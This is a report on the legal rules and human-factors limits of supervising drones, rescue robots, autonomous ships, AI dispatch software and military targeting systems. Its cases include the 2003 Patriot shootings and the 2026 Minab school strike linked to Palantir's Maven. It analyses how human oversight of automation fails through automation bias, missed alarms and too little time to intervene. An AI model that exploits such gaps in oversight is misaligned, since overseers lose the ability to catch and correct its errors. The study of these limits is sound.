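But these rules usually do not bind a fire brigade. The EU's basic aviation law, which underlies the drone regulation, excludes aircraft on police, firefighting, search and rescue, coast guard and similar missions that a public body carries out or commissions. Each country decides how its own services fly, with due regard for safety, and may apply the EU rules to them. Germany, for example, lets its public authorities and emergency organizations fly drones at accidents and disasters without the permits that other operators need.

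The European approach is nearly the reverse of the American one, in which federal law gives fire departments an easier route but the FAA still sets the conditions. European countries are free to move quickly, but fire brigades on either side of a border may have different duties to watch the same model of drone, which could be a problem if they respond to a flood together.

Volunteers, such as a hobbyist who wants to help look for a missing child, remain under the EU regulation unless the authorities have taken them on. In the open category, nobody may fly in or near an area where an emergency response is under way without the responders' permission, because a helicopter crew that sees an unknown drone may have to break off a rescue.

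### Ground robots

No US federal regulation specifically requires a person to watch a rescue robot on the ground. General workplace safety law may apply, but federal inspectors do not cover city and county employees, and only about half the states have their own plans that cover them. For most fire departments, the rules for a tracked robot are the manufacturer's manual and their own procedures.

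The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has a much more specific rule for machines that drive themselves. It replaces a 2006 directive that assumed every moving machine had a driver or operator. The new regulation requires "autonomous mobile machinery" to have a supervisory function where relevant. This is a remote link through which a supervisor receives information from the machine and can give it a few commands.

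The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of where the machine is, what it is doing and whether it is safely positioned. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention. The regulation does not require continuous surveillance, so a supervisor may look away between alerts. But the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is on.

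Through this function, a supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are operating. An ordinary emergency stop is a separate requirement. The machine's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

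A firefighter who wants to steer the robot over a fallen beam has to switch it to remote control, where different rules apply. A remotely controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no confirming signal arrives within a set time.

These requirements suit a tractor or a warehouse truck better than a robot in a collapsed building. An autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed area with protective barriers or have devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Nobody can fence off rubble, so a rescue robot needs the detectors. They have to recognize a person who may be lying still, covered in dust, with only a hand showing. The robot also has to approach people, so a designer cannot simply program it to stop at a distance from anyone it detects.

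Loss of radio contact is harder to deal with because, under a strict reading of the regulation, the supervisory function is no longer active once the link is lost. The robot must then stop where it is, perhaps on the only staircase, even if it could find its own way back to a signal. A manufacturer might argue that backing out is how the robot reaches a safe state. The regulation leaves some room for this argument, since it provides that current technology may not meet every objective, in which case designers should come as close as possible. A cable would avoid the reliance on radio, but it can snag.

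The regulation covers firefighting robots but excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", as well as weapons, aircraft and seagoing vessels. A fire brigade and a police bomb squad could therefore buy very similar robots, but only the brigade's would have to meet the EU's requirements. The exclusion depends on what a machine was designed for, so an ordinary industrial robot must meet the requirements even if a police force buys it.

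Fire services will not have to replace old robots in January 2027, because countries must still allow the sale of machines that manufacturers lawfully put on the market before then. But adding self-driving software to a remotely controlled robot from 2022 counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change and it creates a new danger that calls for extra protection. The brigade, or whoever did the work for it, may then have a manufacturer's duties, including doing a new risk assessment.

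### AI that decides whom to help first

Emergency services may rely on software before they launch a rescue drone. The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if they use it to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or to decide which call gets help first. Article 14 requires designers to ensure that people can oversee such systems effectively while they are in use.

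The article requires the person overseeing the system to be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a recommendation, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the emergency service to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For example, an earthquake might produce 600 calls in an hour, which software sorts by urgency. One caller calmly describes cracks in a wall, and the software ranks the call near the bottom. A dispatcher who knows that the building is a school must be able to move the call to the top. Article 14 does not require the dispatcher to approve the ranking of every call, which would leave six seconds for each, too little time for the approval to mean much.

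The act is less clear about drones. Software that automatically launches a drone after an emergency call may be dispatching a "first response service", in which case Article 14 applies to it. Software on the drone that marks warm shapes as possible survivors probably falls outside that category because it does not make dispatch decisions. That distinction is harder to justify if a commander uses those marks to decide which of two buildings gets the only rescue team.

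The requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment now in force postpones them to December 2, 2027, for this group of systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For now, a European dispatch center can use such software without meeting Article 14.

The act also has an emergency exception. When there is a specific and imminent threat to life, a police or civil protection authority may put a high-risk system into service before it has passed the usual assessment, provided the authority asks for permission during or straight after its use. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system at once and discard its results. This is more lenient than the FAA's approach, which requires permission before the flight. However, an authority probably can't discard the result of a dispatch decision once the ambulance has gone.

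### Ships with nobody on board

The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. The code applies to cargo ships but not to warships or government ships on non-commercial service, so it excludes the vessels most likely to search for people, such as a coast guard's drone boats. It still matters to rescue because cargo ships are often the nearest help when another vessel sinks.

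Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations center on land. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. If the ship plans its own route, the master must approve the plan first.

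The code is stricter than Part 107 about taking control. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to assume the functions the ship performs by itself. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Two control stations must not be able to steer at the same time, and both the center and the ship should show which station has control. If the ship loses its connection and can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have chosen and tested.

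The code does not limit a person to one ship. However, adding a second ship to a remote center may require a review of the original approval, and a screen showing alerts from several ships should sort them by ship. This seems reasonable for vessels whose problems take half an hour to develop, but a drone pilot may have only a few seconds to react.

Under the international convention on safety at sea, the master of a ship that can help must go to the aid of people in distress. Under the code, this duty still applies to autonomous ships, which should have a plan that enables the master to carry it out. Survivors should be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew's help. Once on board, they need somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote center.

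Suppose an autonomous ship reaches a life raft with four people in it at night. The master, 3,000 kilometers away, can stop the ship upwind to shelter the raft, lower a ladder or a net, switch on the lights and speak through a loudspeaker, but cannot climb down to help someone who is too cold to hold on. International law lets a master refuse to help when doing so would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers, but this ship has no crew to endanger. The more likely reason for a failed rescue is that the ship isn't able to help, and a company might have little incentive to equip it better unless governments require it.

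The code also seems to have a drafting problem. Under the code, the master should be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this means the master would have to be on the ship as soon as the first survivor climbed aboard. The drafters can't have meant this, since they asked for a way for survivors to talk to the remote center, but they did not write an exception.

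The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) says that the code "entered into force as a non-mandatory code", so governments may use it but need not. The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026), says that governments will gain experience with the voluntary code, start drafting a binding replacement in 2028, and adopt it by July 2030 so that it can take effect in January 2032.

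Small rescue craft have no such code. National or local boating rules apply to the motorized floats that lifeguards send to swimmers by remote control. At sea, the international collision rules also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Governments and companies disagree about whether cameras and microphones can meet this requirement when no person is watching or listening.

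### Voluntary standards

Under most of these laws, departments must work out their own procedures. The National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, wrote NFPA 2400 to help them do so. The standard covers how a public safety agency should organize a drone program, what skills its pilots and visual observers need, and how to maintain the aircraft. Following it does not replace FAA permission, but it gives a department evidence of good practice if something goes wrong.

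The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed test courses for ground robots, which the standards body ASTM International publishes. Operators drive a robot repeatedly over stairs, gaps and loose blocks, or read eye charts through its camera, and record how often they succeed. No rule requires a fire department to buy a robot that has been through these tests. But the tests produce the kind of figures a crew needs to judge how much to trust a robot, and neither Part 107 nor the Machinery Regulation provides such figures.

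### A drone and a robot at a collapsed building

Suppose a gas explosion brings down half of an apartment building in a US city, three kilometers from the nearest fire station. The fire department has a drone on the station roof and, on a truck, a tracked robot like the camera robot that maps a building and marks possible survivors.

The drone leaves first and, at 15 meters a second, arrives in a little over three minutes, while the trucks are still on the way. A pilot at the station watches its video and a display of nearby air traffic. Nobody can see the drone itself for most of the trip, so the department needs a waiver or a public aircraft authorization that covers flight out of sight. The department must have this permission before the explosion, because the emergency exception in Part 107 covers only in-flight emergencies.

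When the trucks arrive, a second pilot takes over so that the drone can work closely with the crew. The FAA allows a handover during a flight, but one person has to be the remote pilot in command at all times. The new pilot can see the drone and could continue under Part 107. However, the rule on flying over people exempts those who help operate the drone, but not the firefighters digging in the rubble. Unless the drone meets the FAA's safety standards for flight over people, the pilot has to keep it to one side of them or rely on an authorization with different terms.

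If the crew then flies the drone into an enclosed room, Part 107 no longer applies, because the FAA regulates outdoor airspace. A room with no roof and one missing wall is harder to classify, and a careful department would treat it as outdoors.

The robot goes in last. No aviation rule applies to it, and the department needs no federal permit, whether a firefighter drives the robot or it drives itself.

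| Part of the search | Who must watch | Who can take over | Permission needed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flies from the station | The pilot at the station, by video and traffic display | The same pilot | A waiver or public aircraft authorization for flight out of sight |
| Drone circles the building in view | The pilot at the site or an observer, by eye | The pilot at the site | A Part 107 certificate or a public aircraft authorization, plus approval if an airport is close |
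| Drone goes behind a wall | The pilot, by video | The pilot at the site | FAA approval for short flights out of sight |
| Drone flies in an enclosed room | Whoever the department chooses | Whoever the department chooses | None from the FAA |
| Robot under remote control | The firefighter driving it | The same firefighter | None beyond the incident commander's order |
| Robot driving itself | Whoever the department chooses | Whoever the department chooses | None beyond the incident commander's order |

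The legal limit of one aircraft per person does not count ground robots, so a drone's pilot could legally drive a robot as well while an observer watches the drone. Field studies of rescue robot crews suggest this would be a mistake, because one person already finds it hard to drive a single robot and search through its camera.

In an EU country, national law would govern the fire brigade's drone, and it might be looser than the FAA's rules. Stricter rules would apply to the robot if its manufacturer put it on the market after January 20, 2027. It could not operate in autonomous mode without its supervisory function, and a supervisor would need a view of the robot and its surroundings before restarting it. From December 2027, a dispatcher would also have to be able to overrule any AI used to sort the emergency calls.

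The incident commander directs the whole rescue and gives the most important orders at the site, but has no special role in Part 107 or the Machinery Regulation. At intervals the commander may call for silence so that crews can listen for tapping or voices under the rubble. The drone is too loud for this, and the robot's tracks may be too, so the commander can order both to stop. The remote pilot then decides how to land the drone safely.

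## What human supervisors can do in practice

A remote pilot at a collapsed building and a soldier watching an armed drone both have to notice when the machine is about to do something wrong and correct it in time. Most supervision rules are based on the assumption that a competent person can do this.

Psychologists have doubted that people can keep watch reliably for long periods since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Rare events are especially hard to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

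A person who supervises a good machine is watching for failures that seldom happen, and steady reliability seems to make them even harder to catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple simulator while software monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept rising and falling.

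A more accurate machine would still be safer, even though its supervisor would miss a larger share of its errors. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed about 16 percent of tools when one image in ten had one. By the experiment's figures, a machine that errs once in ten decisions would get about 16 errors per 1,000 decisions past its supervisor. A machine that errs once in 100 would get only about three past, but those would be three of its ten errors, so its supervisor adds less protection than the rule-writers probably imagine.

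### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator approves, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The equipment meant to identify it as friendly had probably failed. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 accident summary that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training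 had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders responded by adding a human check. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later study of the shootings. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

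The second shooting happened even though a person had been deliberately placed between the computer and the launch. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Directive 3000.09 now requires a display that shows a weapon's status, which addresses part of this problem, but someone reading the display could still forget what a mode does.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. The crews in both cases had done what the Army taught them, and the board itself criticized training that consisted of "rote drills". It seems hard to blame an officer for trusting a system when the training discouraged questioning it.

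In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in an airspace with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would have been false. A crew taught that the system is nearly always right would not expect so many false alarms. Hawley counted 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

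Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The shootings did not surprise Hawley. He had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, and the Army had since reduced its crews' experience and shortened their training.

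Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of how the rules classify it. He also thinks it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system, even from better crews. These are the judgments of one expert with 35 years of experience on one weapon, not experimental results. He still favors automatic fire against a mass of incoming missiles, where a crew that trusts the machine too little would be overwhelmed.

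After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The batteries fired at nothing after that, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but Iraq launched no more that the batteries needed to shoot at, so the rule was never tested by an attack on the troops they protected.

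### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews accepted a computer's wrong answer under time pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily ordinary people defer to a machine in a similar task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked at ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds apiece and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

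People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After the algorithm's advice, those who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing it, compared with 25 percent for people with a little more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it. People deferred most to a human when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested, but preferred the algorithm when told that the adviser was still in testing.

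Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though. In the practice rounds people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is good evidence about who defers to machines, but weaker evidence about how often a competent operator would let a machine's error through.

A follow-up study of future officers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), comes closer to that question. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had done the same task, were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with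 9.0 percent for the civilians.

Those percentages look small partly because they include trials in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the algorithm was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing.

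Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not randomly assign people to it. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the civilians, and recognized 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores helps but can't rule out other differences between the groups.

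Both groups also reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a serious problem, but that figure is probably too high. The totals, 1,592 and 516 trials, roughly match the number of easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

For supervision rules, the bigger limitation is that every participant received a recommendation to accept or reject, so nobody had to notice a problem when the machine gave no sign of one. Noticing such problems is a large part of a supervisor's job.

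### The strike on the school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 to 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the lower count to a United Nations mission, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer give the higher one. The UN mission also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

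The school stood on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, on land that had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. An unnamed official said that by March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). But more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the findings of its investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October.

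Nearly everything else comes from anonymous officials. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the people choosing targets never saw it because their systems were not connected.

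AI's role in the school strike in Iran is disputed. The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposes which unit should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude model was part of that system. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. No public evidence shows that Claude singled out the school, or that any software ordered the attack without a person's approval.

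Two news reports give opposing accounts of the human failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying US coverage of the inquiry, reports that staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the war, relied on Maven too much, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

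In the first account people overrode an alarm, and in the second they took the lack of an alarm to mean that all was well. Both could be true if the platform gave general warnings about the age of its files but no specific warning about this building. The second would be a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. It would also mean that "human error or AI error" is a poor way to divide the blame, because relying on software for a check it does not perform is a human error that could not happen without the software.

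The military could have done more to settle the matter. As of mid-July, its leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

### The September hearing on the speed of targeting

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that holds hearings but cannot advance bills, held the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington on September 16, 2026. The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

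The pace of targeting in Iran lends some support to that warning. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven, according to Just Security. That is about one every 86 seconds. How much checking each target received depends on the number of people checking, which the Pentagon has not published. Before the war, about 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 people in 2003, Kahn and colleagues note. Working 12 hours each, 20 people could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of work, while 2,000 people could give each target 24 hours.

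Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven's engineers had watched how soldiers worked and designed tools around that to "amplify human judgment" (Stanley 2026). The tools may well do that for each user, but if the military uses the whole gain to handle more targets with fewer staff, each target will get less human judgment.

Speed explains Minab less well than the critics suggest. The site had been in US files for years, and an analyst had spotted the change seven years before the war. The US had plenty of time to recheck the site before the first day of the war, but apparently nobody had that job.

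It is also unclear whether AI targeting has made strikes more accurate overall. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the US began using the software, but a change in the number or type of strikes could also have caused the rise.

### Rescue crews and their robots

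Unlike the targeting staff, rescue teams have needed more people than expected to run their robots. The first known use of robots in a real urban search was at the World Trade Center in September 2001. A team led by the roboticist Robin Murphy sent small tracked machines into gaps too narrow or too hot for people and dogs. The team found remains but no survivors. Jennifer Casper and Murphy (2003) later studied recordings of the work. Operators saw the rubble through a small camera a few inches off the ground, and had trouble telling what they were seeing and where the robot was. A robot usually needed two people, one to drive and one to handle its cable.

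Murphy's group then watched crews in a 16-hour disaster drill near Miami. Operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it, and they kept asking teammates to help interpret the view. In *Up from the Rubble* (2005), Murphy and Jennifer Burke drew on results from three disasters and nine exercises and reported that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one alone. That multiple comes from small field studies and may not hold elsewhere, but the effect is very large. A second person can look for victims while the first drives the robot on a staircase.

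In 2010 Murphy and Burke proposed a starting rule for safe staffing of one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one more. A drone with one camera would need three people, with one to fly it, one to watch the camera and one to look after safety. Two such drones would need five. A department can use fewer people if it shows that the work is easy enough.

Software has since taken over some of the inspection. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe a program that used drone images to assess damage to 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. It took about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds per building, which is too fast for a person to check each result. But drone teams at recent disasters had collected up to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could interpret, so without the program nobody would probably have looked at many of the buildings in time.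 A supervisor can still check a sample, or only the buildings where a mistake would leave someone trapped.

People being rescued may trust a robot even more readily than its operators do. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room first and circled around. Then the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed toward an unfamiliar back exit, although the volunteers could have left through the marked door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a smaller follow-up, it directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

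A hidden researcher was steering the robot, and the volunteers were not trained responders. Some may have guessed that the smoke was part of a study and that the robot's directions were safe. Even so, a fire service that puts a guide robot in a burning building should not count on evacuees to notice when the robot is wrong.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Murphy's rule starts from what a crew needs in rubble. Engineers who hope to have one person supervise several robots usually start from the fan-out formula, which Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed in the early 2000s:

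robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. Suppose a search robot can explore for six minutes before it needs help, and a firefighter needs two minutes to get it working well again. While the first robot works alone, the firefighter has time to help three others, so the formula gives 6 / 2 + 1 = 4 robots.

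This works only if the robots need help one at a time, but real robots get stuck at irregular moments. If the six and two minutes are averages of times that vary randomly, a standard queueing model gives a much worse result.

| | Four robots, perfect turns | Four robots, random timing | Two robots, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two or more need help at once | 0% | 52% | 12% |
| Average wait for the operator | None | 2.1 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
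| Share of time each robot works acceptably alone | 75% | 60% | 71% |

When one firefighter supervises four robots, at least two need attention more than half the time, so one has to wait. A two-minute wait does little harm if a search robot has halted in a corridor, but it is too long for a supervisor to stop an armed robot that has started to attack the wrong vehicle.

The model also assumes that robots need help independently of one another. Smoke, jamming or a bad software update can affect all four at once, and the last one then waits six minutes. Before helping a robot, the operator also has to recall where it is and what it was doing. If that adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the formula's result drops from 4 robots to 3.4. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) included waiting and lost awareness in such estimates for drones, the number of aircraft one person could handle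 fell by up to 67 percent.

At a DARPA field exercise in 2021, however, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots through missions in a mock town. Julie Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload and found that it often crossed their threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. The commander gave orders to groups and left the details to software, which is closer to commanding a company of soldiers than to watching each of them. This would satisfy a rule that requires human judgment about the mission, but not one that requires someone to check every target. The US avoids the problem of supervising many drones at once by limiting each pilot to one, unless the FAA grants a waiver.

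### A time budget for stopping an attack

Even with one weapon to watch, a supervisor can only stop a bad attack if there is enough time. The time left over is:

margin = time available − link delay − recognition − decision − command

The time available runs from the first visible sign of the mistake to the last moment when stopping the weapon would help. Link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the operator. Recognition is the time the operator needs to see that something is wrong, and decision is the time needed to choose to stop the weapon. Command is the time it takes for the operator to press the button, the signal to arrive and the weapon to respond. The figures below are invented but not unusual.

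| Seconds | Gun that fires 2 seconds after choosing a target | Drone that dives for 12 seconds | Missile battery with a minute to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 2.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| Link delay | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | 1.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Decision | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Command | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Margin | −1.1 | 0.5 | 23.0 |

Nobody can veto the gun's first shot, so its supervisor can only prevent later ones. The drone's operator has just enough time on average, but if the total time needed varies around 11.5 seconds with a standard deviation of three seconds, the operator will be too late in about 43 percent of cases. To be late only once in 100 attacks, the operator would need about 18.5 seconds.

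Real reaction times vary at least that much. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car when they felt ready, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An operator who is looking at another drone when the dive begins will be near the slow end of that range.

The battery's column resembles the Tornado case, in which the crew had about a minute. That was enough time to stop, but they didn't because nothing in their training or on their screens led them to doubt the computer. A positive margin gives a person time to correct an error, but they still have to suspect one.

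Designers can give operators more time to stop an attack by making the weapon show its target earlier, attack more slowly or respond faster to a stop command. They can also make the weapon break off unless the operator confirms the attack, so that a late response means losing a target rather than risking an attack on the wrong people. This default suits a drone hunting trucks, but not a ship under missile attack, because a missile the ship fails to stop could hit it.

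### Measures that have helped

The best-supported measure in rescue is using a second operator. This is expensive, and agencies that buy robots to reduce staffing tend to give it up first.

Showing people a machine's failures during training seems to keep them from trusting it too much. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who received some wrong advice in training later checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about it. After the Patriot shootings, the Army similarly added comparable incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, but he also reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.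 Training times had barely increased, and soldiers still left the job before they became experts.

Displays can help if they show the machine's current confidence in its answer. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often and reversed a wrong first response more quickly than those who knew only its overall reliability. Explaining the machine's answer is less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best designs make people verify the answer independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

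One way to force that independent check is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar obstacles with 199 people and an AI that sometimes gave bad advice. The obstacles reduced reliance on the bad advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take too long for an operator with a half-second margin, so they suit target lists and building searches much better than missile defense.

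More automation can also be part of the remedy, even though Minab may have been a case of overreliance on AI. Central Command afterward tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). People are bad at the tedious work of comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of sites, and a program that does this could have flagged a new wall around a school. No results are public yet. Staff may also treat a site without a flag as one that someone has checked, as some of them reportedly did before.

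Agencies could also measure how well their supervisors detect targets. Airports insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see, and record how many each screener catches. A drone unit could do the same with false targets. If an operator caught 40 of 50, the operator's true detection rate would probably be between about 67 and 89 percent. The tests might also improve detection, since Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback reduced later misses. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum for how many of a weapon's errors its operators must catch.

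## Whether supervision rules express distrust

A supervision rule can be read as an official statement of distrust. Buildings employed elevator operators until automatic controls had a long safety record and passengers were used to them. A rule that someone must watch a drone and be ready to take over seems to imply that drones have not yet reached that level of trust. Supervision takes money and staff and often slows the machine down, so whoever wrote the rule presumably expects the machine to fail often enough to justify these burdens.

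Research on trust between people and robots comes close to the claim that supervision rules express distrust, but it mostly concerns operators. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) suggests that reducing a system's autonomy "may signal diminished trust in the system". *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) cites studies in which people intervened sooner the less they trusted a robot. The closest example to a rule is in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), which proposes that a team's written plan should require less autonomy when trust is low and the moral stakes are high, as when an unreliable drone flies near civilians.

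An operator who takes the controls has usually seen something worrying, but a pilot may trust a drone completely and still keep it in sight because the law requires it. The plan in *Active Trust Management* would also spell out people's moral and legal responsibility for what the robots do, which a team would want settled even if its drone were reliable.

### Other reasons to require a person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be when an autonomous weapon kills, because the programmer may have warned about the weapon's limits, the commander can't predict what it will choose, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) makes a similar argument and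 quotes an old IBM training manual's warning that a computer "can never be held accountable". Sparrow probably overstated the problem, because a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for sending it. But that responsibility can be assigned only if somebody has recorded who sent the weapon and what that person knew.

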